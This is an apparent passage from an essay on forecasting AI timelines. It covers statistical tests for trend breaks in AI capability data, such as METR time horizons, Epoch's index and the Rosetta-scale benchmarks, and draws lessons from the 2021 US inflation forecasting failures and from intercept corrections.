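The experiments give little support for replacing a committee with one person to gain speed. A single forecaster can act on the day the evidence arrives, but in the Princeton game individuals made more wrong first moves than groups did, and organisations rarely know in advance who their best forecaster is. One person is better suited to calling an unscheduled meeting when new evidence seems urgent than to setting the official timeline.

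A panel is well suited to deciding whether the trend has changed, because that decision is rare and a wrong answer has serious consequences. The panel can be small, since the groups of four did almost as well as those of eight. Members should each submit a probability before they see anyone else's, and the panel should publish the median and the spread without seeking consensus. They can still discuss the evidence, but the London result suggests that most of the benefit doesn't come from discussion. Members should also use different models, since taking the median cannot remove an error they all share.

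A prediction platform is best at absorbing a steady flow of small news, because many people can revise on any day. But if most users revise as rarely as the average tournament player, a simple median will include many forecasts made before the latest evidence. The platform can give less weight to old forecasts and more to people with good records. Earlier research that Atanasov and colleagues summarise found that such weighting improved accuracy and that small crowds chosen for past performance can beat larger, less selective ones.

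Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI dates yet, but we can observe how people revise their forecasts long before the outcome. In the tournament, how often forecasters revised on one set of questions correlated at 0.98 with how often they revised on another, and those who made frequent, small revisions tended to be more accurate. A platform could use this to choose forecasters for distant questions, but it should not announce the rule, because anyone can make frequent, small changes to a forecast without having learned anything.

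## Testing AI capability data for a change of trend

A panel deciding whether the pace of AI progress has changed will usually start from a chart, but people easily see kinks in charts even when the points are random. Economists therefore use tests that compare how well a trend fits the data with and without a break. On AI data, such tests have pointed to a speed-up in 2024 and, by one measure, another in December 2025. How far these results can be trusted depends on how often the same tests find a break where there is none.

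### The Chow test

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a test for a break at a date chosen in advance. The forecaster needs a measure that follows a straight line while the pace is steady, such as the logarithm of the time horizon. She fits one line to the whole series, then separate lines to the points before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so she has to work out whether the improvement is larger than noise would produce:

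F = ((S1 − S2) / 2) / (S2 / (n − 4))

S1 is the sum of the squared misses around the single line, S2 is the same sum around the two lines, and n is the number of points. The 2 is the number of parameters the second line adds (a slope and a level), and the 4 is the total for both lines.

Suppose the data cover 20 AI models, S1 is 10, and S2 is 6. Then F = (4/2) / (6/16), or about 5.3. If the trend never changed, noise would give an F at least that large in about 2% of cases.

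That percentage holds only if the forecaster chose the date without relying on the data. She could test September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, because she had a reason to expect a change then. The percentage wouldn't apply if she chose the date by finding the biggest kink on the chart.

A large F doesn't prove that the trend has a kink, either, because two lines also fit better than one when a trend bends gradually upwards. The difference matters for a timeline because progress continues at the new pace after a kink but keeps speeding up on a curve.

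### Searching for the date

Forecasters seldom know the date of a possible break. They can run the Chow test at every possible date and keep the largest F statistic, but they then need a stricter threshold, because the largest of many F statistics will often be high by chance.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, used this method on a new measure of AI research skill. In their benchmark, an AI designs machine-learning experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI writes and runs the code. They paid 24 experts to do the same job and used the best expert attempt on each of eight tasks as the standard. If that attempt took 40 hours on a graphics chip and the AI matched its result in 20, the AI's compute multiplier is 2.

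The researchers plotted this multiplier for the 17 models that were at the frontier when they came out. The scan's largest F was 26.5, on 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2. To judge that figure, they simulated 3,000 histories without a break by scattering random errors around a single line, and ran the same search on each. Fewer than one in a thousand produced an F as large. By this measure, research skill had doubled every 14 months before the break and every 3 months after it.

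They also scored the quality of each AI's final result, regardless of how much computing time it took. The largest F was 7.2, on the same date. Noise would produce an F that large less than 1% of the time if they had chosen the date in advance. Because they had searched for the date, the probability was 12%, so they kept a single trend, with a doubling every 14.6 months.

AI models have become much faster at matching an expert, but their final results have not improved to a similar degree. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the best model tested, needed less than half the expert's computing time to match the expert, but its final results were only about 14% better than the expert's. A forecaster who chooses between these measures after seeing both charts can pick the one that supports what she already expected.

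The December 2025 break looks solid on the measure that showed it. It still appeared in 82% of resampled datasets even without the two newest models, and the doubling time after it stayed near 3 months when Jaffe and Sherburn changed which models they included or how they compared them. Cutting each run short lengthened the doubling time, but it stayed within the original margin of error down to a quarter of the full computing budget. The doubling time before the break is much less certain. Its 95% interval runs from 6.6 to 54 months, and only six of the models came out before GPT-5.2.

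A measure with a floor can also produce a false break. If all weak models get the same lowest score, the trend looks flat until models score above the floor, and then it seems to accelerate. Jaffe and Sherburn reduced this problem by comparing older models with GPT-4 instead of with human experts. Their artificial histories treat each model's deviation from the trend as independent, but successive models from one company share data and methods, so several in a row may fall on the same side of the trend line. False breaks will therefore be more common than the test implies.

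The result would matter a great deal if it carried over to research inside AI companies. When Jaffe and Sherburn put it into the AI Futures Project's model with Kokotajlo's August settings, the median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. Each of their tasks runs on one chip and has a clear score, and the benchmark doesn't test whether an AI can choose a problem worth solving.

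### Several breaks, and monitoring as data arrive

A search for one break can mislead if there were two. The Reserve Bank of Australia's model of US productivity allowed only one change, which may be why people seemed to take thirty years to notice it. The econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for finding several breaks. For each number of breaks, a computer finds the dates that minimize the sum of squared errors. The forecaster then tests whether two breaks fit significantly better than one, three better than two, and so on, and stops when another break doesn't significantly improve the fit.

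Each stretch between breaks needs enough points to fit a line, which limits the method on AI data. With 17 models and at least three in each stretch, a search could allow at most four breaks, and with four, most of the lines would be fitted to three or four points.

These tests look back over a finished series. A forecaster who gets new data every quarter needs a monitor, and running a Chow test each time is a poor substitute, since every repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. The usual alternative is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page devised in 1954 for checking factory output. She measures each surprise in units of its normal variation, subtracts an allowance, often 0.5, and adds the result to a running total:

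new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + surprise − 0.5)

The total drifts back to zero when surprises are small or mixed, and climbs when they are repeatedly on the same side. If the surprises in five consecutive quarters are 1.2, 0.9, 1.5, 0.8 and 1.4, the total rises to 0.7, 1.1, 2.1, 2.4 and 3.3. None of these surprises would stand out alone, but an alarm set at 2 would go off in the third quarter.

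The threshold sets how many false alarms she accepts in return for detecting a change sooner. The table uses a standard approximation and assumes a lasting change as large as the normal variation.

| Alarm threshold | Average wait for a false alarm | Average wait to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 40 quarters | 4 to 5 quarters |
| 4 | about 340 quarters | about 8 quarters |

For AI the lower threshold seems better, because two years is a long time to miss a change in pace and a false alarm every ten years does little harm. While the monitor runs, the forecaster has to measure surprises against a fixed trend. If she adjusts the trend after each surprise, later ones shrink and the total may never reach the threshold.

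### A doubling of pace in simulated data

Most AI benchmarks last only a year or two before the best models score near the maximum, which is too short for any of these tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

score = σ(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the same benchmarks, the researchers could estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the frontier rose by about 0.55 a year.

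Ho and colleagues then tested whether this scale would reveal a sudden acceleration. They generated artificial models and benchmarks, doubled the pace of progress at a known date, and fitted two joined lines without fixing the date where they met. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set factor. With realistic noise, they detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection far more than the size of the acceleration did. Detection took about four times as long when they raised the noise from half the normal level to four times that level.

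Ho and colleagues also ran the procedure on artificial data with no acceleration, and it falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and on how long they watched. These false alarms occur because the rule compares two slopes without testing whether the difference could be chance. Shortly after a supposed break, the second slope depends on only a few models, so it can easily come out twice as steep as the first. The procedure is therefore fast partly because it flags accelerations on weak evidence. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for people to investigate.

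On real data, the procedure put a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 a year before the break and 0.689 a year after it, which is 1.95 times as fast and just short of the factor of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set. The data can't distinguish 1.95 from 2, so falling short of 2 doesn't show that there was no acceleration. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the factor fell to 1.7 and the date moved to mid-2024.

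The two to three months also apply only if a new model's scores are available immediately. The paper came out in December 2025, twenty months after the break it found, but that gap isn't a fair measure of the method's lag because nobody was running it in 2024. No one has yet tested the method on the scores as they stood each month.

### What one alarm is worth

A forecaster who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the trend really changed. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance of a change in any given quarter, which is close to the rate if AI progress has changed pace twice since 2019. Suppose also that the test catches 90% of real changes. With a false alarm rate of 38%, Bayes' rule gives

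P(change, given an alarm) = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.38) = 0.045 / 0.406 ≈ 11%

Out of 1,000 quarters, 50 would contain a change, and 45 of those would set off the alarm. The other 950 quarters would produce 361 false alarms, a rate of 38%, so only about 11% of alarms would reflect a real change. That share rises to 25% if the false alarm rate is 14%, which gives 133 false alarms, and falls to 8% if the rate is 54%.

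The alarm should therefore raise her probability of a trend change from 5% to between 8% and 25%, which is enough to justify a closer look but far from enough to accept a new trend. Improving the test's power from 90% to 100% would hardly change these figures. Reducing false alarms would help much more, because quarters without a change are much more common than quarters with one.

#### Adding a second series

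Running the test on a second measure can also improve the odds. A second alarm adds less if the two measures tend to be wrong at the same time, as AI benchmarks often are because they test the same models. If several companies happen to release strong models in one month, every series will jump. The last column below assumes that a false alarm in one series raises the chance of a false alarm in the other from 38% to 60%, or from 14% to 40%. It also assumes that a real change that sets off one alarm sets off the other 95% of the time.

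| False alarm rate | One alarm | Two alarms, independent errors | Two alarms, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 11% | 23% | 16% |
| 14% | 25% | 69% | 45% |

The lack of a second alarm is also evidence. If the first series gives an alarm and an independent second one doesn't, the probability of a real change drops to 2% with the noisier test and 4% with the better one, both below the 5% she started from. This assumes that the second test would catch 90% of real changes. If it would catch only 40%, the lack of a second alarm lowers the probability with the better test from 25% to just 19%.

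Several measures broadly agree that AI progress accelerated in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested four series and found an acceleration in three. A single line best fitted the fourth, a set of machine-learning coding puzzles called WeirdML V2, but that series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it is weak evidence against an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the group's main index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, and finds that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

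METR had suspected the speed-up much earlier. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, METR's original report in March 2025 mentioned that the doubling time might have dropped from seven months to between three and five. That estimate rested on six data points, and METR's January 2026 update supported it. Weak evidence of a change in trend can be right, but in this case it took METR ten months to get enough data to confirm it.

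The cause of the change is less clear than the change itself. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the faster trend to February or March 2024, half a year before the first reasoning model came out, and notes that several non-reasoning models lie on it. This casts doubt on the popular explanation that reasoning models caused the speed-up. The cause matters for timelines because a speed-up from one new training method may fade once companies have used up the easy gains.

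Epoch AI's index doesn't confirm the apparent December 2025 break in research skill. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on the index has advanced at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. The break may be real but limited to research skill. METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate supports a wider acceleration, though it covers only one company.

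#### The Mythos alarm

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared to break the trend in AI capabilities. Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch's index, partly from internal benchmarks, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that its models had followed a straight line until Mythos. With a break placed at an earlier model, Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times as fast. But an analyst chose that date, and the faster rate depended heavily on the last point, Mythos.

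Mythos was 5.8 points above the old trend line, which put it about five months ahead of schedule at the old rate of 13.6 points a year. The next model, Opus 4.7, was 1.0 points above the line, within the normal error. A reader of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* took this as evidence that nothing had accelerated, but Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos, so it couldn't show where the frontier was heading. The public index gave better evidence against an acceleration. As Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, outside estimates on that index put Mythos on the existing trend. In light of METR's later estimate, the warning of an acceleration may have been early rather than false, but in the spring a forecaster would have been right to treat Mythos as one data point.

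### The forecast of a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani looked for a slowdown. Their February 2026 paper, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens as it nears a ceiling, growing fastest at its midpoint. They fitted one to the 15 frontier models in METR's data and dated the midpoint to 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

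The S-curve's squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison is biased towards the S-curve because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues measured both errors on the data they had used for fitting. They acknowledge these limits and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

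An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. GPT-5, which came out two months after the supposed midpoint, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fitted ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours. Opus 4.5 had already reached 4 hours 49 minutes in METR's December measurement, which the paper left out. METR then measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and even the lower end is nearly twice the fitted ceiling.

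Ge and colleagues also proposed a more careful version that multiplies two S-curves, one for basic capability and one for reasoning. It follows METR's trend until about July 2026, then flattens unless there is a new breakthrough. METR's chart has no models after that date, but Epoch's index does. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025, and Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a page listing one researcher's work, gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a gain of about 13 points a year, which is close to the usual pace. The period after July is short but shows no sign of a plateau, and the strongest models on the research-skill benchmark are among the newest.

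METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a general reason to distrust S-curve fits. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. An exponential fit also can't rule out a later plateau, so a forecaster can give a slowdown some probability without predicting when it will happen.

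### Whether the measure itself is even

A break test assumes that equal steps on the scale mean equal amounts of progress. Suppose a model's benchmark score rises from 80% to 90% to 95%. The second gain is half the first in points, but each step halves the share of questions the model gets wrong, so progress is steady if measured by the proportional drop in errors. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* raises this objection to claims of acceleration in general. A benchmark score has a natural scale, but the underlying ability that people care about has no known units.

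*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that time horizons only partly avoid the problem, even though hours are a fixed unit. It reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and allowed any rising relationship between human time and difficulty, where METR had assumed a straight line. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes three minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are the same distance on METR's chart.

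Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight-line version on all twelve measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from the time of GPT-4. A break test on the corrected horizons might show a burst of progress while models crossed the flat stretch, even if their ability was rising steadily.

This doesn't undermine the evidence for a speed-up in 2024. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, and after rescaling, those abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's straight-line assumption had in effect turned its time horizon into a measure of ability, so a change of pace in the published figures is also a change of pace in ability. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their correction hardly affects the strongest models, so later releases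 have barely tested it, but they warn that another flat or steep stretch could appear among tasks longer than METR's current ones.

### Saturated tests and new tasks

METR's task suite is running out of difficult tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's chart ends that month, with Mythos.

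A simple benchmark flattens as it saturates, because no model can score above 100%, and a break test then reports a slowdown that is only in the benchmark. The time horizon has a different problem. Near the top of the range, few tasks hold the fitted curve in place, so the answer depends on choices about the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tried these choices on Opus 4.6, then the strongest model:

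| Version of the analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |

The last row is odd because a better record produced a shorter horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the standard curve has to be shallow to fit those failures, so it also falls more slowly on long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

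The gap between 12 hours and 7 hours 11 minutes is about three-quarters of a doubling, or roughly three months of progress at the recent pace. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried also lower the 50% horizons of recent models and have less effect on older ones, so the published trend may be a little too steep at the end. A calculation error had also inflated recent horizons, and METR's correction in March 2026 lowered them by up to 20%. Noise in the human times may make the trend steeper still, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are probably the ones METR overestimated most.

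Evaluators need more long tasks, because repeating attempts at the same tasks doesn't help much. In METR's data, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, while independent attempts would have agreed in about 60%, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

New tasks alone can shift the measured trend. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task suite by 34%. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a forum summary, gives the doubling time since 2023 as 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The measured pace rose by about a quarter with no new models, an increase more than half as large as the 40% acceleration that Epoch found in METR's data.

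METR's new estimate may well be better, since the larger suite has more long tasks. But *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 earlier models. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed a very different set-up. If the new tasks give longer horizons, a chart that uses old figures for early models and new figures for recent ones will show an acceleration where the figures switch.

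Forecasters will have to make more of these joins now that METR's chart has stopped. The scale that Ho and colleagues built is one candidate, since it predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well and can add harder benchmarks as models saturate old ones. But Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates a new benchmark's difficulty while it has few good scores. If the replacement gave horizons 50% longer than METR's where the two series meet, the combined series would jump by about two and a half months of progress at the join. A forecaster can guard against this by measuring several models on both scales. When she runs the break test, she should let the level of the trend shift at the join and test only whether the slope changed.

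## Deciding how far to move the forecast

A forecaster who accepts that a trend has probably changed still has to choose a new number. US inflation in 2021 shows how hard that can be. Consumer prices rose at an average annual rate of 6.9% that year. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) reconstructs what a standard statistical model would have forecast from data up to December 2020. The model, which predicts each month's inflation from the previous month's inflation and forecast error, gave 3.5%. The Survey of Professional Forecasters averaged 3.9% over its four 2021 rounds, although respondents in the later rounds had already seen much of the year's data.

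Stevanović blames the model's data more than its equations. The data covered 732 months starting in 1960, and only 96 of them, or 13%, came from the inflationary years 1973 to 1980. When a model is estimated on data from two regimes, its estimates are roughly an average of the two, weighted by the number of months in each, so the calm decades dominated the forecast.

The break tests in the previous section would not have helped, because no data from the new regime existed in December 2020. Models that adapt to recent data did worse. One model, whose parameters can change over time, forecast 1.7% because it treated the price falls of 2020 as lasting. Forecasts from five machine-learning methods that used about 128 economic series averaged 3.0%.

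### Three repairs

Stevanović tested three ways to give the inflationary years more weight.

An *intercept correction* adds a model's past forecast errors to its new forecasts. Forecasters usually add the most recent errors, but in December 2020 those came from the calm regime. Stevanović instead ran the model as if it were January 1978 and added its errors for each of the next 12 months to the forecasts for 2021. A more cautious version added the average error from 96 starting points between 1973 and 1980.

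For the second repair, he re-estimated the whole model using only data from 1973 to 1980. For the third, he kept all the data but weighted each month by how close its oil-price growth was to that of December 2020. This left the equivalent of about 33 months of data.

| Forecast made with data up to December 2020 | Average inflation in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 3.5% |
| Intercept correction, errors from 1978–79 | 6.8% |
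| Intercept correction, average error from 1973–80 | 5.0% |
| Model re-estimated on 1973–80 | 6.2% |
| Months weighted by closeness of oil-price growth | 7.8% |
| Outcome | 6.9% |

The 6.8% is partly luck. The same correction gave 4.8% for June, against an outcome of 10.1%, and 8.3% for August, against 3.4%. The 6.8% also depends on the starting point. Errors from 1974 and 1975 would have led to a forecast of falling prices, because inflation dropped in the recession after the first oil shock. Re-estimating the model gave more stable results, with 34 of the 56 periods that Stevanović tried giving forecasts between 5.5% and 8.5%.

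He also forecast 1979 inflation from December 1978, using the first oil shock as the precedent. Actual inflation was 12.5%. The original model forecast 8.0%, re-estimation gave 9.1%, and the intercept correction gave 12.9%. Weighting by oil prices gave 7.7%, worse than the original model, because oil prices were not yet rising quickly. Inflation surged in both test years, so the tests do not show how often these repairs would have predicted a surge that never came.

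The form of the model may matter more than Stevanović suggests. Watson (2026) found that models using only overall inflation did no better than forecasters on the persistent surge that began in 2021, even when the models allowed inflation's persistence to change. Models that also used inflation in separate sectors did better.

#### People who remembered the 1970s

Older Americans raised their inflation expectations sooner than younger ones. In the New York Fed's consumer survey in February 2021, before any large surprise in the data, the median respondent over 60 expected 4.0% inflation over the next year, and the median respondent under 40 expected 3.0%. By the middle of the year, the older group expected nearly 6%, and the younger group still expected less than 5%.

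Stevanović sees this as the human version of the sampling problem, since people under 40 had lived almost entirely in a period of low inflation. But even before 2020, the older group expected inflation to be about half a point higher than the younger group did, so part of its success came from a habit of expecting more inflation. The comparison also doesn't account for other differences between the age groups, such as what they buy. By 2024 the gap had almost vanished, as younger people had now lived through an inflation surge too.

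### What an intercept correction does

Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, worked out why adding recent errors helps after a shift in level. Their model has several variables, but one is enough to show the idea. Suppose inflation tends to return to an average m:

next inflation = m + ρ × (inflation now − m) + noise

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly it returns. If the true average moves to m\* and the forecaster keeps the old one, she will miss by

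average error h quarters ahead = (1 − ρ^h) × (m\* − m)

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the average rises from 2% to 5%. Her forecasts will be too low by 0.6 points one quarter ahead and by 1.8 points a year ahead. These errors will continue as long as she keeps the old average, because the model pulls every forecast back towards 2%.

If she adds her latest error at each step of the new forecast, the errors average out to zero. But the latest error includes that quarter's noise, which she carries into every later quarter. The table shows the typical miss a year ahead if the noise has a standard deviation of half a point.

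| Method | Average rose from 2% to 5% | Average did not change |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Add the latest error | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Add the average of the last four errors | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |

Adding the latest error to the forecast reduces the typical miss only if the average error for the next quarter, here 0.6 points, is larger than the noise. If the forecaster instead adds the average of four errors, the next quarter's average error only has to be more than half as large as the noise, provided that all four errors came after the shift.

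#### When a correction backfires

Correcting for a one-off shock can make a good forecast much worse. Suppose average inflation is still 2%, but a jump in fuel prices pushes it to 4% for one quarter. The uncorrected model forecasts 2.8% a year later, which is right on average. Adding the two-point error at every step raises that forecast to 8.7%, because it amounts to assuming that the average has risen by ten points, the rise that would normally be needed to produce errors of that size.

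Clements and Hendry tested corrections on UK wages, prices and unemployment. They estimated a model on data up to 1979, then forecast the period up to early 1993, when the old relation between the three no longer held. The table shows the model's errors for the level of earnings. A negative average means the forecasts were too high.

| Method | One quarter ahead: average error | Standard deviation | Three years ahead: average error | Standard deviation |
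|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.9% | 1.4% | −8.9% | 3.7% |
| Add the latest error | −0.1% | 1.2% | −3.2% | 12.2% |
| Add the average of the last four errors | −0.2% | 1.1% | −4.1% | 8.0% |

Both corrections clearly improved the forecasts one quarter ahead. Three years ahead, adding the latest error removed most of the bias but raised the typical miss from about 9.6% to 12.6%, while averaging four errors lowered it slightly, to 9.0%. For prices, both corrections made the three-year forecasts worse. Most AI timelines look at least three years ahead, so someone forecasting AI should average several errors before applying a correction, or reduce the correction in later years.

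*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) compares such methods to insurance, because they add variance to forecasts in ordinary years but help after a break. It also notes that many forecasts have failed despite corrections. A forecaster can also remove the old average from the model. NIESR's *Why Did US Inflation Forecasts Fail?* (2023) recommends leaving the constant out of inflation models, because a constant implies that inflation will return to its average by itself. But a model without an average to return to may treat a passing shock as permanent.

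### Weighing two trends in AI progress

The AI case is easier than 2021 in one respect, since data from after the 2024 break already exist. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the best models' capability rose by 0.352 points a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards. A forecaster who thinks the faster pace will probably last, but isn't sure, can give it a weight of 70% and the old pace 30%. Her average forecast for the next three years is then

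0.7 × (3 × 0.689) + 0.3 × (3 × 0.352) = 0.7 × 2.07 + 0.3 × 1.06 = 1.76 points

Ho and colleagues also estimated that a one-point gain on their scale corresponds to a METR time horizon about 40 times as long. The table uses that figure, though it is uncertain over such long extrapolations. The last column shows how long a 1.5-point gain would take.

| Scenario | Points per year | Gain in three years | Growth in time horizon | Time to gain 1.5 points |
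|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace returns (30%) | 0.352 | 1.06 | 49 times | 51 months |
| New pace continues (70%) | 0.689 | 2.07 | about 2,050 times | 26 months |
| Weighted average | 0.588 | 1.76 | about 670 times | 31 months |

She should publish both scenarios beside the average of 1.76, because if either pace holds, the outcome will probably be near 1.06 or 2.07. The average is the best single number for minimising squared errors, but it can be a poor basis for a plan. A company might need a safeguard ready by the time its models have gained 1.5 points. If it plans to finish the safeguard in 31 months, there is a 70% chance that the models will get there four or five months earlier.

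The average also depends on the scale. Averaging the growth in time horizons directly gives about 1,450-fold growth, more than twice the figure in the table. Readers can't know which average a forecaster used unless she shows the scenarios behind it.

She can then revise her forecast by changing the weights. Suppose capability rises by 0.69 points over the next year. If the year's measurement has a typical error of 0.15 points, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the faster pace from 70% to 97%. If the typical error is 0.3 points, the weight rises to only 81%. A gain of 0.35 points would instead lower the weight from 70% to 15% with the smaller error, or to 55% with the larger one.

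Two scenarios are probably too few. METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed is a reason to add a faster scenario, and a slowdown to below the old pace also deserves some weight. A 2026 Dallas Fed review of inflation forecasts similarly favoured combining forecasts and warned against overconfidence.

#### The compromise inside a single trend line

A forecaster who fits one line to all the data is also choosing weights, usually without noticing. The single trend of 0.55 points a year that Ho and colleagues fitted gives 1.65 points over three years, the same forecast she would get by giving the faster pace a weight of 59%. That weight depends on how many models came out before and after the break and how far apart they were, so adding older models to the dataset would lower it even if nobody had learned anything new about the future.

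The single line also gives a misleading range. The 95% interval for its slope runs from 0.45 to 0.67 points a year, which excludes both the pace before the break and the pace after it. The interval is calculated assuming one line, so it doesn't account for the possibility that there are two.

Forecasters should also check whether a break included a one-off jump. Epoch AI found that separate lines for reasoning models and older models fitted best on three of its four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Forecasters who drew one line from the last older model through the first reasoning models would count the jump as part of the yearly pace and predict a similar jump every year.

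### Correcting the output or changing the model

An intercept correction adjusts the forecast without changing the model. That is enough if only the level has shifted, but not if the slope of the trend has changed. Suppose a forecaster in April 2024 kept the old pace of 0.352 points a year while the true pace rose to 0.689. Her forecast would be too low by 0.08 points after one quarter, then by 0.17, 0.25 and 0.34. If she added the last error to her forecast after a year, it would start from the right level, but three years later it would again be too low, by a full point. The International Energy Agency's solar forecasts had the same fault.

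The pattern of the errors helps to show which case she is in, as long as she measures them against the original, uncorrected forecast:

| Errors over several periods | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Same sign, similar size | The level has shifted | Add the average error and keep the trend |
| Same sign, growing | The trend has a new slope | Add a correction now, then re-estimate the trend |
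| Same sign, shrinking | A one-off shock is fading | Leave the forecast alone |
| Mixed signs | Noise | Leave the forecast alone |

Castle, Doornik and Hendry, in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, give a procedure for the second row. They treat a run of growing errors with the same sign as a signal that the trend has changed. They offset the first few errors with intercept corrections, then replace the corrections with a new trend inside the model and test which form of trend fits best. In simulations, they could detect a sudden change and forecast after it with only two or three periods of new data. They illustrate the method on UK demand for money, whose trend changed sharply after the 1984 Finance Act.

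Forecasters should replace a model when it needs a new correction in the same direction each time, or when re-estimating it does not stop the errors. The Bank of England kept adding judgemental adjustments for years without changing its model. In its forecast of November 2026, the AI Futures Project kept its model and discarded the simulations that METR's estimate had ruled out, which was a reasonable temporary correction. A second large miss in the same direction would be a strong reason to replace the model before the next forecast.

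A corrected forecast can be the best one available and still have no implications for policy, as Hendry and Mizon (1999) point out in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*. A forecaster who adds half a point because her model has been too low hasn't learned what caused the gap, so she can't say how much a limit on computing power would reduce it. They suggest starting from the more accurate statistical forecast and using the causal model only to estimate how much a policy would change it. An AI forecaster could take her date from recent trends and use a causal model to estimate the effect of a chip restriction.

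### Choosing a precedent for AI

In December 2020, some evidence suggested a comparison with the 1970s. A New York Fed index of pressure on supply chains was four standard deviations above its average, oil prices were recovering fast, and monetary and fiscal policy were both loose. Stevanović considers the 1970s essentially the only precedent in the postwar US data. He writes that in May 2021 he used that precedent to produce forecasts far above any others at the time, though inflation had started to rise by then.

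AI forecasters have no comparable episode, because the natural measure of similarity is the share of AI research that AI does, and that share is now higher than ever. Weighting past data by closeness on this measure would leave only the newest models. Stevanović's weights kept less than 5% of his months, and 5% of the 17 frontier models in the research-skill benchmark would be less than one model.

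Some episodes can still help with part of the question:

- **The 2024 speed-up** is a guide to how large a break in AI progress can be. Ho and colleagues put the rise in pace at 95% on their own scale and about 75% on METR's time horizons, where the doubling time appeared to fall from seven months to four. Epoch AI's estimate for the time horizons was lower, at about 40%. These figures all describe one episode, and Epoch AI notes that the speed-up it found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically.
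- **US productivity in the 1990s** is a guide to how long faster growth can last. The acceleration lasted about a decade, but it involved a whole economy adopting computers, which is a slower process than training new models.
- **Solar power** is a guide to feedback, because sales lowered prices and lower prices increased sales. AI that speeds up AI research could work in a similar way, but researchers may run out of easy improvements sooner than solar manufacturers did.

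Using these episodes to set the size and weight of each scenario is less risky than copying the errors from one of them. Stevanović got a forecast of 6.8% inflation by copying the errors from 1978, and a forecast of falling prices by copying those from 1974. People who remembered the 1970s had the right precedent in 2021, but a researcher who remembers the funding collapses after earlier waves of AI enthusiasm may be relying on the wrong one now.

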